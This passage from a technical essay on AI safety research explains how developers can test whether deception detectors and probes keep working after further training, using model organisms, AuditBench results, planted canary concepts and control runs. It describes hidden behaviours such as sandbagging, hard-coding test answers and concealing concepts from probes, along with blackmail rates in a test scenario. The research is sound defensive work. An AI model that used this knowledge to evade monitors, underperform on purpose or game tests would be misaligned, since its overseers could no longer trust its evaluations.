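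Organisms also become less useful as a test each time someone adjusts the detector based on their results, because they are then part of the data that shaped it. Clymer and colleagues warn that researchers can game their testbed by trying different settings until a method works, so they generally avoided using the correct answers to choose settings. With few organisms, some setting will eventually do well by luck, just as a developer who tests enough bad models will find one that passes.

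An organism stops being useful for audits by people sooner, because a team that has learned which behaviour it hides can't investigate it blind again. Publishing organisms helps other researchers, but their descriptions and training data may end up in the training data of later models. The developer can deal with these problems by recording each use, retiring organisms that have influenced the detector and training new ones. This is expensive but possible, whereas a developer can't replace a production model just because they have queried it too often.

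### Results from AuditBench

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues announced in March 2026, is the largest of these test sets. Its 56 models come from combining 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of discouraging confession. To implant the behaviours, the researchers trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate them and half on documents that describe them. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The stronger method of discouraging confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

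An automated auditor, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model and set the model's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a second language model recorded a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran every configuration 16 times on each model, which gave 896 runs per configuration.

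The March announcement reported success rates of about 37% for the default auditor, which had no extra tool, and over 50% for auditors with the best tools. The table shows figures from a later version of the paper.

| Auditor's extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
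| Continuing an answer that the auditor began, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools, which use only the model's input and output text. Their advantage over the default came from the helper model, since the same three techniques without it scored about the same as the default.

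White-box tools, which read or change activations, had mixed results. The researchers tested five of them, including the activation oracles and sparse autoencoders described earlier. The tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| Behaviour implanted with | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
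| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

In the last group, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points, although a researcher who had tested only the first group would have concluded that white-box tools help. Surprisingly, training against confession reduced the benefit even of tools that don't need a confession. The training may also have changed the activations, or the tools may have helped less because the auditor still had to confirm its suspicions by talking to the model, which had become harder. The success rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

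The white-box tools helped a great deal on some behaviours. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On the version trained with documents and the weaker method, the default auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. The auditor found it in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

When the researchers examined the tools' outputs, they found that some contained clear evidence the auditor had failed to use. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-continuation tool, the auditor never used it. Some tools misled the auditor. Models that the researchers had pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time on those. In other runs, the auditor had the evidence but didn't work out what it meant. For models that cheat on impossible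 coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming formats, yet the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A probe with a fixed threshold avoids part of this problem because it tests for one property, so nobody has to guess what a flag refers to. People still have to decide whether to believe the flag. A developer should therefore use the organisms to measure the detector's recall and false positive rate, and also how often the people who receive its scores reach the right verdict. AuditBench can't supply the false positive rate, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour and the auditor isn't penalised for wrong guesses.

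The later version of the paper also reports that some of the data for the stronger method contained, by mistake, user messages where the model's answers should have been. Models trained on it sometimes invented a user's reply at the end of their own response. The researchers found this in about 20% of the transcripts they scanned, almost all from models trained with that method. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. A detector could have flagged the faulty models because of the invented replies alone. Testing it on benign twins trained on data with the same fault would have revealed this, because it would have flagged them too.

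### Whether the organisms are too easy

Most organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, in which all the training data concerns one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this leaves traces that a real model might not have. They ran unrelated web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in activations over the first few words. They then translated this average into words and added it to the activations while the model wrote. An automated investigator that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 organisms. The best investigator without these results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

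A simplified case shows how this could make a linear probe look better than it is. The probe's score is w·h + b, for activations h, weights w and a constant b. If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to the activations for every text, every score from that organism shifts by w·δ, including scores for harmless text. The probe may then separate the organism from the original model without detecting the behaviour. Comparing two texts from the same organism cancels the shift, so the developer should also check that, within the organism, the probe scores texts with the behaviour higher than texts without it. Comparing the organism with its benign twin removes most of the shift only if their training data are similar enough to shift the activations in similar ways.

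Researchers can also reduce the marks themselves. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts, the marks became much weaker. When they mixed in equal amounts, their investigators could no longer reliably identify even the general subject of the fine-tuning. However, some models, particularly the smallest Llama, then absorbed the planted belief less well. Mixing may also partly explain why the conversation-trained models in AuditBench were harder to audit, since half of their training data was ordinary chats, though the two kinds of model differ in other ways too.

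The opposite objection is that organisms may be too hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that direct training can produce models that are harder to detect than ones that accidentally learn to sandbag. If a model works out a plan in its written reasoning, a text monitor can read it, but a model trained directly to underperform may not write one down. A developer therefore can't assume that recall on organisms is an upper limit on recall for real misbehaviour.

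A more basic problem is labelling. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Suppose researchers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. Its answers may mislead Alice, but the model has probably learned a reflex and isn't trying to affect what she believes. A model that role-plays a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt may also change what a model believes, so that an apparent lie is sincere.

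Smith and colleagues think that fine-tuned model organisms have much the same problem. AuditBench, for example, trained Llama to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, so the hidden behaviours may be part of a role. If the labels are wrong, even a miss is hard to interpret, because a perfect detector of strategic deception might correctly not flag a reflex, and the test would count that as a failure.

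One reply is to use labels that make no claim about motives. For example, we can measure whether a model scores 10 points higher with a password, then test how well a detector predicts this. This works for some properties, but it doesn't show whether the detector would also catch a model that underperforms for a strategic reason. For properties that involve motives, Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A model that deceives to achieve something should stop when the deception can no longer work, whereas one that deceives by reflex will probably continue. Anthropic's five held-out errors serve a similar purpose, because they distinguish a general objective from a set of trained habits.

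The other reply is to use many different organisms. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like future ones, so researchers should test their tools on models trained in many ways. A detector that works on organisms from several training methods is less likely to depend on a side effect of any one of them. But it may still depend on a feature that all the organisms share. For example, all 56 models in the main AuditBench experiments were narrowly fine-tuned from the same Llama model.

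Averaging the results across groups of organisms can also mislead the developer. If a detector catches 95% of document-trained organisms and 25% of conversation-trained ones, its average recall of 60% is far from its recall on either group. When the developer doesn't know which group the production model would resemble, 25% is the safer figure to plan around.

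## Planting harmless concepts as known targets

A developer can test a detector on model organisms, which are altered copies of a model. If a known target is harmless, the developer can also put it into a model before a training run and follow it through the run. A harmless target used this way is called a canary concept.

### How the test works

Before the training run, the developer teaches the model something harmless that it didn't know, such as the customs of an invented festival. They fit a probe for the festival using the same layer and kind of classifier as the reserved detector, and a similar number of examples. They record the probe's d′ and its recall at a 1% false positive rate, then store the probe, its threshold and its test texts. After the training run, they pass the same texts through the new model and score them with the stored probe.

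Planting a harmless concept, such as a festival, tests the method behind the reserved detector. A deception probe can't detect the festival concept, so the developer doesn't run it and uses no queries. But an activation oracle answers questions about activations, so the developer can ask the same tool about festivals and deception. If that tool is the reserved detector, each use counts as a query.

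A probe can find the festival in a text just because the text names it, so the test texts should refer to it indirectly, through details the model could have learned only from the planting. The developer should also fit a probe on a copy of the model that never learned about the festival. If that probe does equally well, the texts themselves contain enough clues to identify the festival.

Canary concepts are easy to confuse with canary strings, which are unique runs of characters placed in documents. If a model can later complete the string, the document was probably in its training data. A developer who plants a canary concept already knows what went into the model and wants to find out whether a detector can still find the concept.

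Both tests depend on a measure that can change. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) planted captions that contained 16-character codes and then trained the model further. The model's top choice was correct in 100% of cases when this further training included the captions again, and in 88% when it did not. An average called mean20 stayed flat both times, so someone using only that measure would have missed the difference.

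### Earlier experiments with planted targets

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested tools on planted targets by putting 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden flaw that makes a network give a wrong answer when a certain feature appears. One trojan made the network label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Because the researchers knew all the triggers, they could measure whether a tool helped people find them.

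One benchmark tested 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an image, using pictures that already contained a trigger. Most barely beat a simple edge detector, if at all. Tools that generate new images to make the network give a particular answer did better, though triggers based on an image's overall style were still very hard to find. The benchmark compared tools on a finished network, so it doesn't show whether a tool keeps working after the network is trained further.

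In *Concept Poisoning*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues used a planted concept as the detector rather than as the target. They first trained GPT-4.1-mini to answer rudely whenever a trigger word appeared. They then trained it to begin its response with "TT" whenever the text it was given was rude, though the model's own responses in this training were never rude. On 100 factual questions, the probability of "TT" as the first word predicted rude answers with an AUROC of 0.787. In a control model that had learned to link "TT" with excessive enthusiasm, the trigger didn't raise this probability.

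A harder experiment went less well. The researchers taught GPT-4.1 to associate the meaningless word "elm" with real use and "esk" with being tested, then used the two words' probabilities to classify prompts. Accuracy was about 65%, but it fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when they swapped the words. The original model already gave "esk" a higher probability on two standard sets of test questions, so some of the apparent success was probably luck. A developer using arbitrary words in canary concepts should also test with the words swapped.

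Betley and colleagues stopped the project partly because the results were weak and partly because planting changes the model. A signal may therefore come from the planting and provide no evidence about the original model, which is also a problem for canary concepts.

No published study seems to have used planted concepts to check a reserved detector across a real training run, so this use remains a proposal. The closest work is *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026), which studied how to plant ideas in models with less damage. It followed some of them through later training and measured how planting affected existing probes.

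### Choosing the concepts

A canary concept should be new to the model, unlikely to come up in later training, and plausible. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted probes to tell true statements from false ones, and tested each probe on a subject it had not been fitted on. The probes classified most of the planted falsehoods as false, but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. An implausible claim, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, may therefore make a poor canary, because the model may represent it differently from anything it learned normally.

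The canaries should also be about as hard to find as the reserved detector's real target, because very easy canaries can all pass while the reserved detector stops working. Suppose training reduces every probe's d′ by 2. At a 1% false positive rate, a canary probe that starts at 6 still has about 95% recall, so the developer sees almost no change. A reserved detector that starts at 3 falls from 75% recall to 9% at the same false positive rate.

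It is harder to plant a concept of the same kind as deception, because deception is something the model does, not a subject that texts can be about, like a festival. Bluffing in an invented card game would be closer to deception and still harmless. But teaching the model to bluff might change how it represents deception, which could affect the reserved detector. Planting a mixture of close and distant concepts would show whether the method fails more often for concepts closer to deception, and the developer could plant the close ones in a copy of the model first.

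### Planting by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on invented documents is the best-tested way to plant a concept. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write news articles, textbooks and other documents that treated a fact as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the ordinary pages, the model brings up the planted fact in unrelated conversations. Mixing them in also weakens the traces of narrow fine-tuning, which a probe might otherwise detect instead of the concept.

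Planting can damage detectors before the training run begins. Nutter and colleagues fitted probes for truth on an unmodified Qwen3-14B and used them to separate statements about real things from those about fictional ones. After they used documents to plant a behaviour in the model, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65. The model also became worse at telling fact from fiction in general. It gave Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 3% before. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the probes' AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

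The developer should plant the concepts first, then fit the probes and take the "before" measurements. Otherwise they would blame the training run for damage that the planting caused. The same order applies to the reserved detector if the developer plants the concepts in the model that detector will be used on.

Nutter and colleagues reduced the damage with a technique they call grafting. They trained an early version of the model, from before its chatbot training, on the invented documents, then added the resulting weight change to the finished chatbot. With grafting, the AUROC on Qwen fell to 0.75 instead of 0.65. In another model family, the same weight change also worked on several later versions.

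A canary grafted after the training run can't show how that training affects a canary, because it wasn't there during training. It could still be useful for comparison. If an old probe misses both the original canary and a newly grafted copy that the model demonstrably knows, forgetting is a less likely explanation for why the probe missed the original.

Developers who don't want an invented festival in their product could plant it in a copy of the model and train the copy on the same data. This roughly doubles the cost of the run, and the result applies directly only to the copy.

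### Reserving a direction or injecting one

Fine-tuning leaves the model to decide how to represent a concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose the place in advance. During training, their method adds a penalty for each example labelled with the concept:

penalty = 1 − z·v

Here z is the example's activation vector and v is the reserved direction, both scaled to length 1. The penalty is zero when the two point the same way. Other terms keep different examples from crowding together.

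The researchers tested this on small networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to place red in the reserved direction, and all 60 networks in each experiment developed the intended layout. When the researchers removed the red direction from one network's activations, it could no longer reproduce red but still reproduced lime and purple perfectly. Deleting the weights for that direction also damaged cyan, because the network had used the same dimension for other colours. They fixed this by adding terms that pushed every example away from the dimension early in training.

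The method is attractive for a canary because the developer knows where to look without fitting a probe. But this also makes the test less relevant to a reserved probe, whose target has no reserved direction. The developer would have to turn off the penalty before the training run under test, or the penalty would hold the canary in place and guarantee a pass. Nobody knows yet how well the method works at scale. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary from the same project, lists both transformers (the type of network behind language models) and the use of many anchors at once as future work. It also responds to the objection that the method trains on model internals, pointing out that the penalty never discourages the network from representing a concept.

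The developer can also add a concept's direction to the activations while the model runs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) obtained such directions by subtracting a model's activations in one scenario from its activations in another that differed in one respect. It then added them to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The researcher knows the right answer, and the model can't have forgotten a concept that was just inserted.

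For a linear probe with weights w, however, the result can be trivial. As with the shift from narrow fine-tuning, adding a direction v at strength α to the activations the probe reads changes its score by exactly α(w·v), which a developer can calculate without running the model. The test is informative if the developer injects v at an earlier layer, so that the model processes it before the probe reads the result, or recomputes v from the trained model. If w·v is lower with the recomputed v, the concept's direction has moved away from the one the old probe uses.

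The size of the injection also matters. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), the raw length of concept directions grew about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41 of Gemma-3-27B, so the researchers set each injection to a fixed fraction of the activation's length. *Steering Awareness* (2025) used random directions of matched length as controls. A detector that responds as strongly to random directions as to concept directions is reacting to the disturbance, not the concept. Both studies tested whether models report injections, not how a separate detector performs.

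### How many concepts, and who knows about them

Some concepts are much easier to detect than others. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected 500 concepts into a model and divided them into successes and failures by how often the model detected them. A single canary could therefore pass or fail because of the concept the developer chose.

As with model organisms, the number of concepts limits what the developer can conclude, however many texts they use for each. If all 10 canaries pass, the method could still fail on up to 26% of similar concepts, at 95% confidence. With 40 canaries, the number of facts that Slocum and colleagues planted in one model, that upper limit falls to 7%. But planting more can make the model less accurate. The 12 trojans in the image classifier reduced its accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

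The people who run the training shouldn't know the concepts, because they may add texts about the festival to the training data or stop the run when the canaries happen to look good. A referee can keep the list, search the training data for the planted names and release only the final result. Casper and colleagues kept four trojans secret when they published 12 others. A developer could likewise hold back some canaries for later runs.

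### Checking that the model still has the concept

Even a perfect detector won't find the festival if the model hasn't retained it. The developer therefore has to test retention separately, by asking the model questions whose answers depend on the festival. Slocum and colleagues used both direct and indirect questions. After teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles.

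The model without the planted concept should answer the same questions for comparison. In one experiment by Nutter and colleagues, a model that had never read about certain invented companies and people gave them a 53% chance of being real. A model that had read about them and was then trained as a chatbot on 200,000 examples gave them about 95%, so the planted belief had survived that training. Without the comparison, the planting would have seemed to account for the whole 95%.

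Other planted traits fade during later training. Nutter and colleagues also tested a 120-billion-parameter model whose earlier training had included documents about good values. According to its creators, the model never used blackmail in a test scenario before its chatbot training, while a version trained without the documents did so 19% of the time. After chatbot training, the rates were 31.5% with the documents and 37% without them. At that point, a detector for the planted values might have found little simply because little of them remained.

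Failing the questions doesn't prove that the model has forgotten, either. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with models' own answers in six model families. In every model, probes could tell almost perfectly whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Several models still answered badly before they were trained as chatbots, and that training fixed their answers. When the task was to recognise text written by AI, the same kind of training made the answers worse on average, although probes still separated the texts well.

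When a model fails the questions, the developer should fit a new probe on labelled examples. If the new probe finds the concept, the model still represents it but doesn't use it in its answers. If the new probe doesn't find the concept either, the most likely explanation is that the model has forgotten it.

### An example with ten concepts

Suppose a developer plants ten concepts. Before training, the model answers questions about all ten, and each concept's probe has 75% to 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate. The developer decides in advance that a concept still counts as found if its probe has at least 60% recall at the old threshold. After training, the developer gets the following results.

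| Number of concepts | Model answers questions about it | Recall, old probe | Recall, refitted probe | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | 68–88% | Not needed | Still found |
| 1 | No | 1% | 1% | Forgotten |
| 1 | Yes | 14% | 79% | Remembered but no longer found |

The forgotten concept can't count for or against the detector, so the detector found eight of the remaining nine (89%). Without the questions, the developer would have counted two detector failures instead of one. They should still report the forgotten concept, because training may have changed the model most where concepts disappeared, and leaving those cases out may make the detector look more reliable than it is.

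For the remembered concept, if resetting the threshold to 1% false positives brought recall back to about 80%, the scores would only have shifted, and the developer could keep the old probe with the new threshold. If recall rose only to 20%, the old probe would have degraded, and the refitted probe's 79% would show that the information is still there in a form the old weights don't pick up. A control run without the suspected ingredient would show whether detection of the same concept also drops there.

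With one failure in nine, the method could be failing on as many as 43% of similar concepts, at 95% confidence. The developer can solve the problem for the festival by refitting because they have labelled examples, but they may have none for the reserved detector's real target.

Refitting can also introduce a new failure. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues to a secret word without saying it. In the clearest case, an activation oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on a model with the same secret word named it 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other words. A linear probe could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so they had received the information but left it out of their answers. They had apparently learned to do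 this because the word was present throughout their training. A probe refitted on examples with and without the concept should be less prone to this failure, but a developer who refits an oracle on a model containing canaries should keep the old oracle for comparison.

### What a pass supports

If the canaries pass, the developer has evidence that the method still works on this model for concepts like the planted ones. The test is useful for detecting broad damage. If training had changed the activations so much that each probe independently had a 50% chance of failing, nine canaries would all pass only about once in 500 runs.

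Nine passes provide almost no evidence about damage limited to the concept that matters, because the canaries would pass with or without it. Such damage is plausible even in ordinary training. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), fine-tuning preserves most of a model's representation but can change the parts that safety training targets. Few training runs push a model to change how it represents an invented festival, while many aim to change how it handles harmful requests. In *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) also found that a model can hide one concept from probes while unrelated concepts stay readable.

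A failure is more informative. If the model still knows a concept but the old probe no longer finds it, even though the same probe still works after a control run, the method has failed on a target that nobody had reason to hide. The developer then has good grounds to doubt the reserved detector too, and to test it on model organisms before relying on its next low score.

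## Designing a comparison before and after training

Model organisms and canary concepts give the developer cases with known answers. The developer scores these cases before and after a training run, keeping everything else the same, to find out how the run changed the detector. A control run shows how much of the change would have happened anyway. The steps below come from published experiments, but combining them to check a reserved detector is a proposal.

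### What to save and decide before the run

The developer should save the whole model, including its tokeniser, which splits text into the units the model reads. A saved probe should include its weights, constant and threshold, the layer and text positions it reads, and any rescaling of the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* rescaled activations using averages and spreads from the original model, and kept those values when it applied the probe to later models. Recomputing them on the new model would have partly refitted the probe. If the detector is a language model run by another company, that company may change it without notice, so a version the developer can store is safer.

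The developer needs two kinds of test case. A fixed text is a complete transcript that both the old and new models read, so its label can't change. A fixed prompt is a request that each model answers in its own words. This shows what happens when the new model writes differently, but somebody has to label the new answers. In a small check by Duan, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read responses and by 0.030 for probes that read prompts, so testing only on prompts could understate the damage.

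Every score should be stored with an identifier for its case. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed probes through the training of several open models. In one analysis they sorted 400 cases per checkpoint into groups, but the saved results didn't identify the cases, so they could report that a group had grown but not which cases had moved into it.

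The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Before his main experiment, Duan decided to count a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, to treat a probe as unusable if its AUROC was below 0.70 after the update, and to exclude probes that started below 0.75. The 0.05 limit allows a much larger loss of recall for some probes than for others. If the scores for both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, a fall from 0.98 to 0.93 cuts recall at a 1% false positive rate from about 72% to 41%, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 cuts it only from about 13% to 9%. A limit on recall would be easier to interpret for a detector with a fixed threshold.

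To conclude that the detector still works, the developer also needs to set the largest loss it will accept. *Linear Probes Transfer* found almost no change in AUROC on its main test, but it reports similar observed accuracy rather than equivalence, because its error bars allowed a loss of up to 0.045. Suppose the developer will accept a loss of 10 points of recall and measures a loss of 4, with a margin of error of 8. The real loss could be as high as 12 points, so the detector hasn't passed.

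After the run, the developer scores all the cases in one session. Scoring the production model can count as a query, so a referee should release only the comparisons that the developer planned beforehand.

### Subtracting a control run

A fall in recall doesn't show which part of the training caused it. Suppose the developer suspects spillover, meaning that a penalty based on a different detector has damaged the reserved one. For the control run, they train another copy of the saved model on the same data for the same number of steps, but without the penalty.

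*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used this kind of matching to study how training on wrong answers affects activations. For each of five models, it fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and another on plausible but incorrect ones, keeping all other training conditions the same. Comparing the second copy with a model that had not been fine-tuned could have made the effects of fine-tuning in general look like effects of the wrong answers.

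Suppose the developer gets these results, using separate test cases for the two runs:

| Run | Recall before | Recall after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the suspected ingredient | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Control | 88% | 80% | 8 points |

The calculation is

(90 − 70) − (88 − 80) = 12 points

The developer attributes 12 of the 20 points to the suspected ingredient and the other 8 to the rest of the training. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It depends on the parallel trends assumption, which *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines as

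E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰)

E is the average, Y₀⁰ and Y₁⁰ are the outcomes before and after if nobody receives the treatment, and A records who actually receives it. For the detector, this means recall would have fallen by the same amount on average in both runs if neither had included the ingredient. According to *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025), the change in the control group has to capture every influence on the outcome except the treatment.

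Researchers who use this method on existing data usually can't choose who gets the treatment, but a developer can start both runs from the same saved model, which makes the assumption much more plausible. If the developer also measures recall on the same fixed texts, both runs start with the same recall, and only the final figures need comparing.

When the starting points differ, the answer also depends on the measure, because two runs that would have lost equal amounts of recall might not have lost equal amounts of d′. The choice hardly matters in this example. Assuming equal losses of recall gives 12 points, and assuming equal losses of d′ gives about 13 (with normal scores and a 1% false positive rate). If the control had fallen from 60% to 52%, the first assumption would still give 12 points, but the second would give 16.

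The 12-point estimate is also uncertain. If each of the four recall figures comes from 100 independent true cases, the estimate's 95% margin of error is about 15 points, so the ingredient might have had no effect. With 200 cases per figure, the margin is about 10 points.

A control run helps the developer find out why recall fell, but it doesn't improve the detector. Whatever the cause, 70% is the relevant recall when the developer decides how far to trust a low score from the finished model.

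### Repeating both runs with different random seeds

Two training runs with identical settings can produce different models because chance affects things like the order of the training data. A random seed fixes these choices, and repeating the training with different seeds shows how much they matter.

Suppose the developer repeats the control run with five seeds, and recall falls by 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 points. The average drop is still 8, but a 20-point drop in a single run with the suspected ingredient is no longer convincing, because the 95% margin of error on the 12-point difference is about 14 points. If five runs with the ingredient average a 20-point drop with a similar spread, the margin shrinks to about 7 points. Testing the same few models on more cases wouldn't solve this problem.

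Duan trained three versions of one safety update with different seeds and found that the median change in AUROC differed by at most 0.024, about half of what he counts as a big drop. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used only one seed and warn that their results are noisy.

Few developers could afford to repeat a full production run five times. They could instead repeat a late stage of training, or a shorter version of the whole run, and use the spread in the results as a rough guide to how much full runs would vary. The production run would still be a single run, and its detector could by chance do worse than the detector in any of the repeats.

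### Resetting the threshold and refitting the detector

Once recall has fallen, the easiest comparison is between the old threshold and a new one set on clean cases from the new model. If the new threshold restores recall, the model has evaded the detector without degrading it. The developer should compare false positives too. In *Linear Probes Transfer*, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. At the same threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% on one group of later models, although AUROC had changed little.

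If a new threshold doesn't help, the developer fits a new detector of the same kind on the new model. It should read the same layer and use the same number of labelled examples as the original. The developer should then test both detectors on cases neither has seen. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* updated its probes using the same labelled prompts and answers as the original fit, so a change in the examples couldn't explain a change in the probe. As with the canary concepts, if the refitted detector works and the original doesn't, the new model still represents the property.

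The refitted detector can also reveal a loss that a simple before-and-after comparison hides. For one Llama model, *Linear Probes Transfer* reports these AUROCs:

| Probe | Model it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | 0.908 |
| Original | New | 0.897 |
| Refitted | New | 0.930 |

The original probe's performance fell by only 0.011 on the new model. But the new model's true and clean cases had become easier to separate, and the original probe missed part of that improvement. The study divides the original probe's d′ on the new model by the refitted probe's d′ to measure how much of the available separation the original probe kept, which was 88% here.

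A refitted detector's accuracy is not a reliable measure of how much information remains in the model. In one comparison by Ravulapalli and Chadha, a probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training on coding tasks, while refitted probes fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, but Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against concluding that outdated weights caused that half and lost information caused the rest, because their comparison doesn't separate the two causes. A refitted linear probe might miss information that the model now stores in a more complicated form, or the developer might have too few examples to fit it well.

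A refitted probe can do worse than the original. In one of Wehner and Fritz's experiments, probes set aside before training had an AUROC of 0.866 afterwards, while probes refitted after training had 0.770. The information was still there, because the old probes were using it. One possible reason is that training had made toxic answers rarer. The original probes learned from 500 responses each. At the toxicity rates measured on a separate set of prompts, 500 responses would contain about 115 toxic answers before training and 55 after.

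Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same unlabelled texts through both models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. He then applied the original probe, unchanged, to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. Maps fitted on wrongly paired texts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on correct pairing.

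This could be very useful for a reserved detector whose target has no labelled examples in the new model. But Duan tested it after ordinary updates, and a map fitted on ordinary texts might not help if training changed only the activations related to deception. The developer should also choose the mapping method before the run.

### Reading new text through the old model

After training, a probe's scores on a model's own answers can fall because the model writes different text or because it represents the same text differently. To separate these causes, the developer runs the new model's text through a saved copy of the old model and applies the original probe to that copy. The old model's weights haven't changed, so any difference from the original results must come from the text.

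The developer can also do the reverse and have the new model read the old model's text. Suppose all four combinations give these results at the old threshold:

| Text written by | Text read by | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Old model | 90% |
| New model | Old model | 82% |
| Old model | New model | 60% |
| New model | New model | 50% |

Changing only the text lowers the detector's performance by 8 points, and then changing the reader lowers it by another 32. In the opposite order, changing the reader lowers it by 30 points and changing the text lowers it by another 10. The exact split depends on the order, but most of the loss clearly comes from how the new model represents text. If the two orders produced very different splits, the developer should report both.

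Each model has to read the full transcript, including the original prompt and any written reasoning. When a model rereads its own text this way, its activations are the same as when it wrote the text, apart from small numerical differences. But when the old model reads the new model's text, it may not have all the knowledge the new model had. For example, if the new model learned a fact during training and then lied about it, the old model might be unable to recognise the lie. A low score would then reflect the old model's lack of knowledge rather than a change in writing style.

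A developer could permanently keep the old model to read the new model's text, and run the probe on the old model's activations. Changes in the new model's activations then couldn't break the probe, but the probe would become a kind of text monitor, with no access to those activations.

The position a probe reads may also matter. Laubrock swapped activations between versions of a model to find where training had changed its judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In both models he traced this way, the change from the middle layers onwards came from activations at positions after the text rather than in the text itself. A probe that reads the end of the prompt might therefore fail while one that reads the text still works. To check this, the developer could fit probes at both positions before training.

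### What each pattern of results suggests

The table applies when the developer has measured the behaviour without using the detector. Recall after resetting is measured at the original false positive rate, and the results in the old model's column come from the original probe.

| Behaviour after training | Recall, old threshold | Recall after resetting | Recall, refitted detector | Recall, new text read by old model | Likely explanation |
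|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | High | High | Not needed | Not needed | The detector still works, provided false positives haven't risen |
| Continues | Low | High | Not needed | Not needed | Scores have shifted, and a new threshold is enough |
| Continues | Low | Low | High | High | The new model represents the behaviour differently |
| Continues | Low | Low | High | Low | The new model writes differently, and the old probe misses the new form |
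| Continues | Low | Low | Low | High | This kind of detector can't find the behaviour in the new activations, or there were too few examples to refit it |
| Continues | Low | Low | Low | Low | The detector doesn't work on the new form of the behaviour, or the labels are wrong |
| Gone | No true cases | No true cases | No true cases | No true cases | There is nothing left to detect in the new model's answers |

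If the behaviour has gone, the new model's answers can't show whether the detector still works, but the developer can have the model read fixed texts that contain the behaviour. If the original probe still flags those texts, its low scores on the new model's answers are more believable. This test isn't conclusive, because a model might represent its own deception differently from deception in a text it is reading. Model organisms made from the new model would be a stronger test.

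### When training changes the test cases

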